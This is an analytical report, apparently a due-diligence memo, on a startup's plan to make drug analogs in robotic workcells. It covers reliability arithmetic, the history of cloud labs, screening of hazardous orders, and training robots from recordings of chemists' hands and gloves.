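Purity is easier to check because the client can measure it again. Merck's chemists required more than 95% purity in their follow-up work, while GSK's standard for its unpurified mixtures was 80%. The buyers of the Enamine library reanalyzed 1% of the compounds when they arrived. For a batch of 51, that would be less than one compound, so a small client does better to check all of them, or at least every one that looks unusually active.

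The most useful check is whether the assay gives the same result when repeated. A client can send the contractor the same compound under two labels, or include the original lead in every batch and see whether its measured strength drifts. Two measurements of the same compound's strength often differ by a factor of two through ordinary assay variation, so chemists usually want at least a threefold difference before they call one analog better than another. If the contractor's results scatter by a factor of ten, most of the differences between the 51 compounds are probably noise, and the client cannot use them to choose the next batch.

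## Automating the bench and running it day and night

Warp plans to make its customers' analogs in robotic workcells, O’Shei reports. A workcell is a group of instruments that, served by a robot, carries out a fixed set of laboratory steps. Warp hopes to speed up the work with robots that can run around the clock, according to 凤凰网. It also plans to record its chemists' hands, which suggests it wants robot arms for steps that no standard machine does. Other laboratories have put robots on wheels or changed the chemistry so that a simpler machine can do it.

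### Fixed workcells

Most laboratory robots are closed machines that do one job. Mahajan (2026) calls them boxes in *Heuristics for lab robotics, and where its future may go*, an essay that draws on conversations with 16 people. A common box, the liquid handler, costs $40,000 to $100,000 and can accurately measure out thousands of tiny doses, but it cannot carry its plate of samples to the next machine. A robot arm does that in a workcell, which combines an arm, several boxes and scheduling software. The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks has a large example in Boston, with one-armed robots in glass cases and a track that carries equipment between them (Michigan Public, 2026).

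A workcell is good at repetition, but an engineer has to set up each new procedure. Mahajan assumes this takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, or $4,000. That adds 40 cents per run over 10,000 runs but $80 per run over 50, in which case he thinks a laboratory might as well have a person do the work. He thinks that engineers could automate most laboratory procedures, but that researchers rarely repeat one often enough to recover the set-up cost.

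A contractor can repeat a procedure more often than any one of its customers. Setting up an amide coupling for a single order of 100 analogs would cost Warp $40 per compound, but spreading that set-up over similar orders from 50 customers would reduce it to 80 cents. Medicinal chemists rely on a few reactions, so Warp could start with a few procedures and pool its customers' orders. Pooling works only if one procedure suits many customers' molecules, which is more likely for amide couplings than for reactions that need a metal catalyst.

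### Mobile robots and general-purpose arms

A laboratory can also leave its instruments where they are and send a robot to them. Burger, Maffettone and colleagues did this at the University of Liverpool in *A mobile robotic chemist* (2020). Their wheeled robot ran 688 experiments in eight days, looking for mixtures that use light to make hydrogen from water. The best mixtures were six times as active as the ones it started with. The robot only had to mix ingredients and measure gas, not purify a product.

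The Liverpool group moved closer to drug chemistry with *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues, 2024). Mobile robots carried samples from a synthesis machine to a mass spectrometer and a nuclear magnetic resonance instrument, and software used both results to decide which reactions to continue. People could still use the same instruments, so a young company could automate part of a laboratory this way without buying a second set of expensive equipment. The robots may take a minute or two to cross a room, but that hardly matters when a reaction takes hours.

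General-purpose robot arms are cheap compared with the instruments around them. A popular model, the UR5, costs about $25,000 to $35,000, has six joints and lifts five kilograms, according to Mahajan. In *Development of a robotic system for automatic organic chemistry synthesis* (2019), Lim, Leow and colleagues had an arm copy a chemist's movements with unmodified equipment. The arm carried out a Michael reaction, a common way to join carbon atoms, with a 34% yield, about what a chemistry undergraduate got. That yield would be high enough for most analogs, but a laboratory also has to know how often the arm succeeds over hundreds of reactions.

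Medra, a San Francisco company founded in 2022, wants to make robot arms intelligent enough to operate instruments made for people and correct their own mistakes. Mahajan visited and watched an arm take a sample out of a centrifuge, uncap it and transfer it to another vial. He thinks robots will soon notice a badly seated pipette tip and try again, but are still far from learning a whole procedure from a video. He wrote this in February and warned that it could be out of date within a year.

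AI can already do some of the engineer's work in setting up a procedure. In Bai, Zhao and colleagues' *Self-Building Labs*, AI agents developed robot skills in simulation and then refined them on real equipment. The robots made cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals, in 96 wells. The experiment had 19 robotic stages, including eight hours at 60 °C. People set the goals and approved the plans. If agents can do this for drug chemistry, the $4,000 set-up cost will fall and short runs will become worth automating.

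### Changing the chemistry to suit the machine

The chemist Martin Burke and his group at the University of Illinois simplified the chemistry first. Their machine builds a molecule by adding ready-made blocks one at a time. After each addition, it holds the growing molecule, rinses away the excess block and releases the molecule for the next step, so each compound doesn't need its own purification method. The group made 14 classes of small molecules this way, according to the Illinois News Bureau. At first, each new bond between carbon atoms took about a day. Wang, Angello and colleagues report a machine about ten times as fast in *Rapid automated iterative small-molecule synthesis*.

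Burke co-founded and owns shares in Excelsior Sciences, which has licensed the technology, as Rudzinski notes in *New publication charts a path to democratized molecular innovation*. Excelsior has announced $95 million in funding, including a $25 million grant from New York State. Its chief executive, Mike Foley, argues in Cure's *Chemistry Needs a Reset* (2026) that machines are bad at "doing thousands of different things thousands of different ways". He compares Excelsior's blocks with those used to make peptides, short chains of amino acids, which machines have assembled for decades.

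Foley is right that standard blocks would make a robot's job much easier. But they suit a contractor like Warp less well, because the customer chooses the molecule. If a customer's lead contains a core that the blocks cannot form, Warp has to use other chemistry or turn down the order. A company that designs its own molecules can stick to structures its machine can make. Excelsior goes too far when it says, in Chemical Industry Journal's *AI chemistry platform could ‘reshore drug discovery & materials manufacturing’*, that earlier automation failed because it copied traditional chemistry. The company Onepot sells compounds that its automated laboratory makes with traditional amide and Suzuki couplings.

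### Powders, sticky liquids and air

Powders can clump, cling to the container or float away, so a robot that can weigh one powder may fail with the next. Onepot avoids most of this problem by dissolving a sample of each building block when the bottle arrives. From then on, its liquid handlers measure the solution, as Tyrin, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *onepot CORE*. This method does not help with building blocks that dissolve poorly or spoil in solution.

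Different liquids also need different settings. Mahajan reports that water is easy for a liquid handler to transfer and glycerol, a syrupy liquid, is hard. The engineer has to work out, mostly by trial and error, how fast the machine should draw up each liquid, how long it should wait and how fast it should pull the tip away. A chemist working by hand sees the liquid lagging and slows down without thinking.

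Some reagents react with oxygen or moisture, so Onepot uses a liquid handler inside a glovebox, a sealed case that keeps air out, to set up reactions that need them. This works, but even simple repairs are awkward because technicians have to make them through thick rubber gloves. Chemicals can also damage the equipment. *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (2025) lists corrosive compounds and solvents that can dissolve parts of the apparatus.

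Purification is difficult because every reaction leaves a different mixture. Onepot's software writes a separate purification program for each mixture, which the company says considerably raised its success rate. Solids can still block a needle or foul a vessel, and then a person has to intervene.

An automated laboratory may also fail to detect impurities in its compounds. When Onepot checked 24 of its compounds by nuclear magnetic resonance, the spectra of all 24 fitted the intended structures. But one amide that looked 100% pure on the routine instrument was about 95.4% pure, probably because of leftover starting material. Most customers would accept an error this small, but the routine instrument could also miss an impurity large enough to distort an assay.

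### What the newer laboratories have achieved

Onepot is the best guide to what Warp might do soon. The company, also in South San Francisco, sells small batches of new compounds to drug researchers. Its automated platform uses seven reactions, and commercial partners had tried three of them by January 2026. *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* gives figures from Onepot's own people, with an average success rate of 50–88%, depending on the reaction, and an output of tens of compounds a day. Chemists at AbbVie and Janssen achieved success rates of 68% and 76%, which fall within Onepot's range, so its robots seem to be about as successful as chemists at ordinary reactions.

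Onepot's speed is more impressive. Its fastest order, of 30 compounds, took five business days from start to shipment, and its median delivery time in the United States is just under ten. Its first order, of 50 compounds, took 12 business days, but each synthesis took only one or two. Onepot spent the rest of the time waiting for building blocks, so it dropped several suppliers. Running the robots all night would have done little to speed up that order.

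Onepot also showed in biological tests that a series of its compounds blocks DPP4, an enzyme that diabetes drugs target. The measured strength of a drug it remade closely matched that of a commercial sample. This is good evidence that a mostly automated laboratory can make usable analogs.

It is much weaker evidence about long syntheses. Onepot's catalog of 3.4 billion possible compounds mostly covers products one reaction away from purchasable building blocks, and the company plans to add multistep chemistry later. Its models also remove reactions that are likely to fail before customers see the list. A customer with a difficult lead cannot count on finding the right analogs there. Warp will have to make analogs on request, often in three or more steps, so it should expect a lower success rate than Onepot if it uses the same methods.

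Chemify, a Glasgow company, opened something closer to a factory, its first "Chemifarm", in June 2025 and raised more than $50 million that October. *Turning molecule making into a digital workflow* (Pharma Manufacturing, 2025) describes how an operator receives a kit of ingredients and a digital recipe, loads the ingredients and starts the run, which moves through a series of automated stations. Having people prepare and load each job avoids some of the hardest robotics. The article doesn't give the number of compounds made or the success rate.

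Lee Cronin, the founder of Chemify, says an earlier group of chemistry start-ups failed because they bought expensive robots between about 2019 and 2021, ran through their cash and found the chemistry too hard, while laboratories in India and China offered the same work at commodity prices. He believes the approach can now succeed because of AI and a programming language for chemistry, both of which he sells. The earlier failures are still a serious warning for Warp, which has also bought robot arms before its robots can do the work.

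The other well-funded laboratories have published less that bears on Warp's business. Excelsior and Medra have described their approaches but do not appear to have released counts of finished drug analogs. Lila Sciences wants AI to run experiments in robotic laboratories. Amazon has committed up to $100 million to a program that will use Lila's laboratories, Newsroom America reports, but the program will test coolants, fuels, packaging and quantum materials, so it will reveal little about making drug compounds.

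Ginkgo used a workcell to test 36,000 conditions over six rounds, with OpenAI's GPT-5 helping to direct the work. The aim was to make proteins more cheaply without living cells, and costs fell by 40%. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* points out that Ginkgo's engineers still had to adjust reagents by hand. The task also suited a workcell, because mixing liquids in plates over and over is much easier for a robot than purifying 100 different products.

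Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* describes a laboratory that runs reactions in microliters, or millionths of a liter. The laboratory, working with Google's Gemini 4, devised and confirmed a new one-pot reaction for drug-like molecules in 31 days. Reactions this small are a cheap way to find good conditions, and Warp could use them to find conditions that work for difficult analogs. But they usually make too little product to deliver to a customer, who may need several milligrams for a full set of assays.

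None of these companies appears to have published how often people intervene. A success rate of 80% could come from robots that worked alone or from technicians who spent the day clearing blockages, and the costs would be very different. Warp's customers will care mostly about the compounds, but its investors should ask for the number of interventions per 100 finished compounds.

### What happened to Transcriptic and Emerald

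Companies with remote-controlled laboratories have promised something similar since the early 2010s. Max Hodak founded Transcriptic in 2012 so that scientists could order experiments through a web page, with robots doing the work and people handling what the robots could not. The industry calls this a cloud lab. Transcriptic later merged with the microscopy company 3Scan and became Strateos.

Strateos's most ambitious project was a laboratory in San Diego for the drug company Eli Lilly. Eli Lilly (2020) called it the first cloud lab to combine automated biology and chemistry in a closed loop. It grew out of a $90 million investment in Lilly's San Diego site. In April 2023, Strateos shifted from running its own laboratories to building them on customers' premises. It said its customers wanted this, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Strateos shifts strategy to on-site cloud labs* (2023).

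Lilly sold most of the San Diego laboratory the next year to the British contractor Arctoris, which moved the equipment to Oxford, as Fierce Biotech reported in *Eli Lilly sells Life Sciences Studio lab to Arctoris*. The equipment included modules for biochemistry, screening and cell biology. The article mentions none for making compounds, although Lilly had presented automated chemistry as a main feature of the laboratory. Lilly may have kept its chemistry machines, but the sale suggests that automated testing was easier to sell than automated synthesis.

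Mahajan writes that Strateos "folded in 2023", but *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* describes it as still running two laboratories in California. That description must be at least partly out of date, because the San Diego equipment went to Oxford in 2024. Mahajan may mean that the cloud-lab business ended, not that the company closed in 2023.

Strateos's explanation for the change is plausible, though a company has an incentive to describe a retreat as a response to demand. A cloud lab for everyone has trouble with both large and small drug companies. A large company that repeats the same experiments thousands of times can justify its own robots, while a small one often wants 50 runs of something new and so faces the $80 set-up cost in Mahajan's example.

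Emerald Cloud Lab, which appeared two years after Transcriptic, is still running and has had about 170 employees for the past two years, Mahajan reports. It survived by being less open. New customers have to contact the company first and write their experiments in Emerald's own programming language, and contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. At one point Emerald planned to cut 30 jobs, close its San Francisco offices and move some of the work to Austin because of a lack of suitable buildings, according to the company's explanation in Becker's Hospital Review's *Digital biotech company cuts jobs, shuts down San Francisco offices*.

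Carnegie Mellon University based its own cloud lab on Emerald's platform and now connects more than 80 robot-controlled instruments across two cloud labs. It announced in *Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry Selected by NSF* that it will receive up to $20 million over four years from the National Science Foundation. Public money can support a laboratory that many researchers each use a little, a kind of demand that Transcriptic struggled to serve.

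Warp avoids one of these problems because it sells finished compounds instead of time on its machines. Customers do not have to learn a programming language, and if a robot cannot make an analog, a Warp chemist can make it by hand. But Warp has to pay for every failed run, because a drug company paying per compound will not pay for one it doesn't receive. A cloud lab can charge for machine time even when the customer's experiment fails.

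### How reliable a robot has to be at night

A laboratory that runs day and night operates 168 hours a week, just over four times a chemist's 40-hour week. Slow reactions gain less than fourfold, because chemists already leave them running overnight. Suppose each of three steps needs three hours of handling and a 15-hour reaction. A chemist can do one step a day and finish on the fourth morning. A robot working continuously needs 54 hours, or two and a quarter days. The robot saves the most time at weekends and on short reactions, where it can start the next step during the night.

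But the robot has to work through the night without help. Suppose a synthesis needs 30 handling steps, such as opening a vial, adding a liquid or moving a plate. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the robot finishes the synthesis without help 74% of the time (0.99^30). If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, that rises to 97%.

A night's work contains many syntheses, so the difference grows. Suppose a workcell has to complete 20 of them one after another, or 600 steps. At 99%, it should expect six faults. At 99.9%, it should expect 0.6, or about three faults every five nights. How many compounds are ready in the morning depends on whether one fault stops the whole workcell:

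| Success per step | Syntheses that finish without help | Nights with no fault at all | Finished by morning if a fault stops everything | Finished by morning if the robot sets the failed vial aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 0.2% | About 3 of 20 | About 15 of 20 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 55% | About 15 of 20 | About 19 of 20 |

A robot that succeeds 99% of the time but can set a failed vial aside finishes as many syntheses as one that succeeds 99.9% of the time but stops at its first fault. Medra's emphasis on recovering from errors therefore seems sensible. Detecting and correcting nine out of ten mistakes would also raise a robot's success rate from 99% to 99.9% without better motors or grippers.

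Because reactions take hours, laboratories often move a whole batch through each step together. This makes a fault that stops the whole workcell even worse. If the workcell completes step one for all 20 vials before starting step two, a fault overnight leaves 20 half-made compounds, some of which may spoil before anyone arrives.

Handling faults add to the losses from failed chemistry. In the earlier example, 51 of the 100 designs survived the three reactions. If every handling fault ruined the compound, 38 would remain with handling steps that are 99% reliable, and 50 with steps that are 99.9% reliable. Warp could repeat the lost runs, but it would have to pay for the ingredients again.

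Real faults cluster more than this calculation assumes. One box of badly made vial caps could cause ten failures in a night and then none for weeks. For the same average number of faults, clustering means more nights with none and a few nights with many. Some faults also go unnoticed at first. If a robot adds half the intended dose, its software still registers the step as complete, and nobody finds out until the compound fails to appear.

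*Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) covers laboratories where robots run experiments around the clock. Someone at home with a camera feed can restart a program or tell an arm to try its grip again, but cannot clean up a broken vial. At 99% reliability and six faults a night, Warp might as well pay for a night shift, but at 99.9%, one person on call could probably look after several workcells.

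A demonstration video would prove very little about the robots' reliability. A robot that succeeds at 99% of steps completes a 30-step synthesis without a fault about three times out of four, so Warp could film a perfect run on its first or second attempt. To be 95% confident that fewer than one step in 1,000 fails, Warp would need about 3,000 steps in a row without a fault, or 100 complete syntheses. It should count every run over several weeks, including the ones it stopped early.

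### Fire, runaway reactions and dangerous orders

An unattended laboratory needs protection from accidents that a chemist would normally notice. In a runaway reaction, the mixture gives off heat faster than the vessel can lose it. The heat speeds up the reaction, which makes more heat, until the solvent boils over or the vessel bursts. Small vials are much safer because they have more surface to lose heat through for their volume. Doubling every dimension of a vessel gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface.

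Milligram batches would therefore be much less risky for Warp to run at night than the larger batches of shared intermediates that chemists make first. Warp should run those larger batches, and any reaction new to the laboratory, during the day. Chemify's system accepts a recipe only if the ingredients are in stock, the reaction is safe and the company has already validated it on the machine. Onepot removes highly reactive building blocks from its catalog, which probably prevents some accidents as well as failed syntheses.

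Fire is the other main danger, since many common solvents burn easily. The laboratory needs good ventilation, only small amounts of solvent near the robots, and fire suppression that suits both solvents and electrical equipment. Temperature and pressure sensors should be able to shut off the heat even if the main software has crashed. The emergency stop needs careful design, because halting every machine could stop the cooling and stirring that keep a reaction under control.

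Warp should also check every order against lists of controlled drugs and chemical weapons before it buys the ingredients. A chemist who makes a compound by hand sees its structure and may recognize something dangerous, but a robot will follow any recipe, including a harmful one. Because analogs are new by design, a slightly altered version of a dangerous compound may not be on any list. Software can flag structures that are too similar to listed compounds, and an experienced chemist should decide whether to go ahead.

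*No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* recommends that laboratories screen customers as well as their requests, and that common standards stop a rejected customer from simply switching suppliers. Burke has proposed similar safeguards for automated chemistry, including central monitoring and independent audits, according to the Beckman Institute's *Publication in Science charts a path to democratized molecular innovation* (2026). His laboratory is assembling an international task force on the subject, which expects to report in early 2027.

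Drug companies expect their unpublished structures to stay secret, and central monitoring would make that hard. Warp could screen orders on its own computers and send only suspicious ones to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. It could also let auditors test the system with made-up orders instead of showing them real ones.

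## Teaching robots from chemists' recorded work

Warp plans to record its chemists with cameras and gloves to train its robots to do laboratory tasks, 凤凰网 reports. This is a form of learning from demonstration, or training a robot on recordings of people doing a task instead of programming each movement.

Recordings of a chemist's hands can help a robot learn to fill a vial, but a model that predicts which reactions will work has to be trained on reaction results. Warp does not appear to have explained how it will use the recordings to train robots, but published work from other groups shows how it would probably do this.

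### From a chemist's hands to a robot's movements

The first step is to record the work. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence put a camera on each person's head and, in some tests, one on each wrist. Software then tracked the head camera's movement and the 3D positions of 17 points on each hand. The company asked people to repeat each task many times and keep their hands in view. A chemist reaching behind a flask in a fume hood will often hide their fingers, so Warp may need gloves that track the fingers without a camera.

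Gloves can also measure force. *OSMO* (Yin, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a glove built at Meta with 12 sensors on the fingertips and palm. Each measures how hard the hand presses and how hard it drags sideways, from 0.3 to 80 newtons, or roughly the weight of 30 grams to 8 kilograms. Chemists would presumably have to wear a disposable glove over it to keep solvents off the sensors, and the extra layer could make delicate work harder.

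Next, software lines up the recordings in time. If the glove readings lag the video by a fifth of a second, the model may learn to lift a vial before gripping it. Kareer and colleagues also added written labels for what each arm was doing, so the model could connect movements with instructions.

The third step is to translate human movements into ones the robot can make, because its fingers and joints differ from a person's. Yin and colleagues used software to find joint angles that would put the robot's fingertips where the person's had been. The software skipped any position that would cause a collision or move the wrist too fast. Their robot hand was about the size of a human one, which made this easier. Even a simple grasp can be awkward to copy. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026) reports that chemists like to pick up vials from the side, which keeps a robot arm near its joint limits.

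Force readings also have to be translated from person to robot. Yin and colleagues avoided this by putting the same glove on both. In *GIFT*, Sarusi (2026) instead converted the readings to newtons for both the person and the robot, so the robot hand did not need its own touch sensors. With this approach, Warp might not need to fit delicate sensors to robots that work around solvents.

The fourth step is to train a model. Each training example pairs the camera images, joint positions and touch readings at one moment with the movements that came next. Yin and colleagues' model predicts 16 small movements at a time, but the robot makes only the first four before the model predicts again from new readings. This lets the robot adjust if the object slips. The model in *Feel the Force* (2025) also predicts how hard the robot should grip, and a controller tightens or loosens the gripper to match.

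Finally, the robot practices on real equipment while people correct it. In a method called DAgger, the robot attempts the task, people supply the right movements for the situations it gets into, and these corrections go into the next round of training. *EgoSteer* (2026) reports that 8.3 hours of this practice raised the success rate from 22.5% to 62.5% on four tasks that the robot often failed, each attempted ten times. That is a large gain for about a day's work, but a robot that fails more than a third of the time is still far from useful in a laboratory.

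### Why touch matters for caps, syringes and powders

Chemists detect some problems by touch and adjust. A loose cap can look the same as a tight one on video, but it lets solvent evaporate overnight. A syringe plunger may stick and then jump forward when the chemist pushes harder. Powder can pack together and resist the spatula.

Physical Intelligence found it hard to judge from video how far a person's hand had closed around an object, so its model learned when to open and close the gripper from recordings of robots alone. Warp's gloves should help with this problem.

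The direct evidence that touch improves performance is encouraging but limited. Yin and colleagues trained a robot to wipe marks off a whiteboard using two hours of human demonstrations and no robot recordings. With touch, it erased 72% of the marks on average, compared with 56% using only vision and joint positions. But they ran each version only 12 times, and the results varied so much that the 16-point difference could easily be due to chance. The types of failure are more convincing evidence that touch helps. The robot often pressed too lightly or dropped the sponge without touch, and these failures disappeared when touch was added.

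Sarusi's results suggest a more limited role for force readings. A model using only vision failed in all 15 attempts to grasp the object. Adding the robot hand's position was enough for it to succeed, and the force readings then determined how hard it gripped. Grip strength still matters for a chemist's glassware, which a robot can drop or crush.

### Whether human recordings help robots

Kareer and colleagues collected 14 hours of human recordings for four household tasks. Each task included something that the robot recordings did not cover, such as an unfamiliar kitchen or a new rule for sorting eggs. They then compared a model trained on robot recordings alone with one trained on both:

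| Task | Human recordings | Robot recordings only | With human recordings | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 3 hours | 32% | 71% | Successful attempts |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 3 hours | 25% | 50% | Successful attempts |
| Clearing new objects from a table | 3 hours | 53% | 63% | Objects put in the right place |
| Sorting eggs by color | 5 hours | 57% | 78% | Eggs put in the right carton |

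Human recordings were nearly as useful as a similar amount of robot recordings for the egg and dresser tasks, but robot recordings were much better for the table task. The wrist cameras helped with the dresser and the table but made little difference to the other two tasks.

These gains depended on a model already trained on a large and varied collection of robot recordings. When Kareer and colleagues started from models with little or no such training, adding the human recordings did not help. Warp is therefore unlikely to teach an untrained robot much from a few hours of video. It would need to start from a good general robot model, either someone else's or one it trained at considerable expense.

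*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used much more human video. The team, mostly at the chipmaker NVIDIA, trained a model on 20,854 hours of it and tested the model on a robot with two dexterous hands. The five tasks included unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. The average score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours, and the gains showed no sign of leveling off. The robot got points for partly completed tasks, so a score of 0.71 does not mean it succeeded 71% of the time. The researchers also gave the robot up to 100 demonstrations of each task, with a person steering it.

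Ten chemists who each recorded four hours a day for 230 days a year would give Warp 9,200 hours a year, so it would need a little over two years to match NVIDIA's hours of video. Warp's recordings would be much closer to the work its robots have to do, but much less varied than NVIDIA's videos, which covered nearly 10,000 settings and more than 43,000 objects. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which variety mattered more than the number of demonstrations. Warp would probably do better to start with a general model and use its chemists' recordings to adapt it to laboratory work.

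Newer results also support combining human and robot recordings. *Motus2* (2026) reports how often a robot hand succeeded at five tasks, including screwing in a light bulb, in 20 attempts at each. The robot failed every time until it was trained on human video, which raised average success to 51%. A further round of general training on robot data raised it to 84%. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, the model Kareer and colleagues started from, failed every attempt at all five tasks even after training on the new robot. Warp should therefore choose its robot hands early, since changing them later could waste some of the training.

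Most of these tasks are household ones. The closest test to Warp's work is in *Compact Task-Aligned Imitation Learning for Laboratory Automation* (2026), in which Suzuki, Nakamura and colleagues trained a two-armed robot on about eight hours of demonstrations. It cleaned test tubes with a brush in 8 of 10 attempts, picked scattered tubes off a tray and racked them in 9 of 10, and spooned powder into a tube in 9 of 10. Training took about 18 hours on one desktop computer. But people had steered the robot during the demonstrations, so the researchers did not have to translate human hand movements into the robot's. The average success rate was 87%, but with only 30 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 96%.

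Other work on laboratory robots tests basic skills or runs in simulation. *LabDex* (2026) sets tasks such as pouring water into a flask, pressing a heater's button and putting a funnel back on its stand, while *Pipette* (2026) simulates tasks in biology laboratories. Nobody appears to have published a test of Warp's whole idea, in which working chemists wear cameras and gloves and robots learn drug chemistry from the recordings.

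The recordings should at least capture details that written procedures leave out. *TARMAC* (2025) compares written laboratory procedures with videos from teaching laboratories. The videos showed many small but essential actions missing from the procedures, such as securing glassware before using it. An engineer working from the written procedure could miss them.

### How learned movements go wrong

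A small error can lead to larger ones. Suppose a robot puts a vial two millimeters too far left. The chemists' recordings may not show a vial in that position, so the model is more likely to get the next movement wrong, which takes the robot further from anything it has learned. If a robot has a 1% chance of going off course at each of 30 steps and never recovers, it spends about four steps off course on average. If it always recovers before the next step, the average is 0.3 steps.

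Good chemists make this problem worse because they rarely make mistakes, so their recordings show few recoveries. Warp should keep the recordings of dropped caps and crooked needles. It will also have to let the robots make mistakes during practice and show them how to recover.

Translating hand movements into robot movements also introduces errors. Yin and colleagues' robot often failed to wipe away the whole mark, with or without touch data. They blamed small position errors from tracking the hand, converting its movements and calibrating the camera. An error of a few millimeters matters little when wiping with a sponge, but it can make a needle miss a vial.

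Robots have trouble with transparent glassware because many of them measure distance with infrared light, which glass bends or lets through. A robot may measure the distance to the bench behind a flask instead of to the flask. In *MATTERIX* (2026), which trained robots in simulation, a real arm succeeded in 9 of 12 attempts to pick up and place laboratory objects, and transparent glassware was a particular concern. In *TransGraspNet* (2026), an attempt succeeds only if the robot lifts the vessel 30 centimeters, holds it for three seconds without slipping, moves it and sets it down upright. Warp could make the problem easier by keeping vials in fixed racks and using colored caps, so that its robots rarely have to find clear glass on a crowded bench.

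New equipment is another problem. Zheng and colleagues tested a robot on unscrewing caps from three water bottles, a task not included in its general training. They gave it one robot demonstration and 100 human ones for each bottle, and it succeeded 55% of the time. In some failures, it removed the cap but then lost its grip on the bottle, which could spill solvent in a chemistry laboratory.

According to Core Memory's *A Hundred Robots Are Running A Bio Lab*, Warp's competitor Medra fits its robot arms with cameras and nine kinds of sensor, and its founder was proud that one arm had learned to open and close an instrument's glass door easily. A person could do that without training, even if they had never seen the instrument. *TARMAC* lists fitting the tight rubber seals that chemists use in air-sensitive reactions as a challenge for robots, and says wrapping delicate glassware is well beyond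 their dexterity.

A wrong dose may be the most damaging failure because cameras can easily miss it. A typical small reaction might need 5 milligrams of a building block. If 1 milligram sticks to the spatula, the dose is 20% too low, but the video looks almost the same. An air bubble in a syringe has a similar effect. If the reaction fails, Warp could wrongly blame the chemistry.

The published tests mostly do not measure whether a robot dispenses the right amount. NVIDIA's syringe task scored a robot on pulling the plunger to draw up liquid and pushing it to inject, but not on how much liquid it moved. Suzuki and colleagues had their robot move powder but did not require it to deliver a set weight. The gloves would not catch these errors either, because a missing milligram is far too light for a fingertip to feel. Warp needs to weigh the vial before and after each addition, and it should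 include those weights in the training data with the video.

A robot can also stop when its model's predictions are uncertain. *SAFE-CHEM* describes a system that switches to a different control method when uncertainty is high, but tests it only in simulation. Checking for uncertainty should catch an unfamiliar flask more often than a wrong dose that looks normal.

### Learned or programmed movements

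Ordinary programming is usually better for a task that a laboratory repeats thousands of times with the same vials in the same places. A liquid handler follows the same instructions every time, and engineers can trace a fault to a specific instruction. Learning is more useful when objects move around. Suzuki and colleagues also had their robot replay a recorded movement without adjusting to what its cameras showed, and it failed all 30 attempts. That comparison is unfair to programmed automation because the tubes were scattered on a tray, whereas a well-designed workcell would keep them in fixed positions.

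The choice depends on how often Warp will repeat a task. Suppose programming a task costs $4,000, as in Mahajan's example, and the finished program fails once in 1,000 runs. Suppose also that recording and training cost only $300, which would pay for three hours of demonstrations at the same $100 an hour, and that every failure costs $30 in lost chemicals and cleaning up. The total cost of setting up the task and dealing with failures would then be:

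| Number of runs | Programmed, 99.9% success | Learned, 87% success | Learned, 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | About $4,000 | $500 | $315 |
| 1,000 | $4,030 | $4,300 | $600 |
| 10,000 | $4,300 | $40,300 | $3,300 |

At Suzuki and colleagues' success rate, learning is cheaper up to about 930 runs. At a 99% success rate, it would still be cheaper after 10,000 runs if the training cost no more, but that is a big assumption. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found that failures fall as a power law with the number of demonstrations. If quadrupling the demonstrations halves the failure rate, going from 87% to 99% success would take nearly 180 times as many, and Suzuki and colleagues' eight hours would become about 1,400. Practice with corrections may reach 99% much faster, as *EgoSteer*'s results suggest, but somebody still has to supervise it.

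Precise tasks need even more data. In the same experiments, the logarithm of the number of demonstrations needed rose linearly with 1/(P − c), where P is the error that the task allows and c is a limit specific to the task. If a certain gap between P and c requires 10 times as much data as a task where precision hardly matters, half that gap requires 100 times as much, and a quarter of it requires 10,000 times as much. Programs supplied the demonstrations in these experiments, so the exact relationship may not hold for recordings of people. But it suggests that Warp should not use learning to steer a needle into a narrow opening if a cheap metal guide would do.

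Programming robots may also get cheaper if AI agents do more of the set-up, which would reduce the advantage of teaching them from recorded work. It makes sense to use liquid handlers and automatic balances to measure doses, and learned movements for the awkward jobs between machines, such as opening unusual caps, loading instruments and clearing up. A robot that did only those jobs could still save chemists a lot of time.

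### A test on new glassware

Warp could test a learned skill over a weekend. It could pick a short task that customers' orders often require, such as opening a vial, adding 5 milligrams of powder and closing it again. After training, someone outside the robotics team would buy ten types of vial that the robot has never handled. The robot would then do the task 100 times with each type, without anyone touching it or controlling it remotely. At two minutes a run, the 1,000 runs would take about 33 hours.

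A run should count as a success only if the powder is within, say, 5% of the target weight, the cap seals and nothing has spilled. Warp can check the weight with a balance, and can find leaks by leaving solvent in a sample of the vials overnight and weighing them again. It should report the results for each type of vial, since an average success rate of 95% could hide one type that the robot drops half the time.

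If the robot had no failures in 1,000 runs, Warp could be 95% confident that the true failure rate on similar vials was below about 0.3%. With ten failures, the rate would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%. Suzuki and colleagues' experiment had only 30 attempts, so even if the robot had succeeded every time, the true failure rate could still have been nearly 10%.

To find out whether the cameras and gloves were worth buying, Warp would have to run the test twice, the second time with a robot trained without the chemists' recordings. That robot would get the same general model and the same amount of practice and correction as the first. If it did as well, Warp could stop recording its chemists.

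## Training chemistry models on the laboratory's results

Warp plans to train its robots on recordings of chemists at work and its chemistry models on the results of their experiments. Nexithon Technologies describes the cycle Warp hopes for, in which experiments produce data, the data improves the models, and better models let the laboratory run more experiments.

Weil argues that AI has changed software engineering and mathematics more than chemistry because chemistry depends so heavily on experiments. "The models need to see that data," he told Bloomberg, as Stanciuc quotes him. He is probably right that the data is missing, but chemical predictions are also slow to check. If missing data is the main problem, each order could improve Warp's models for the next one and give the company a growing lead over competitors. The laboratory would be useful mostly for testing the models' predictions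 if slow checking is the main problem.

### What the models would predict

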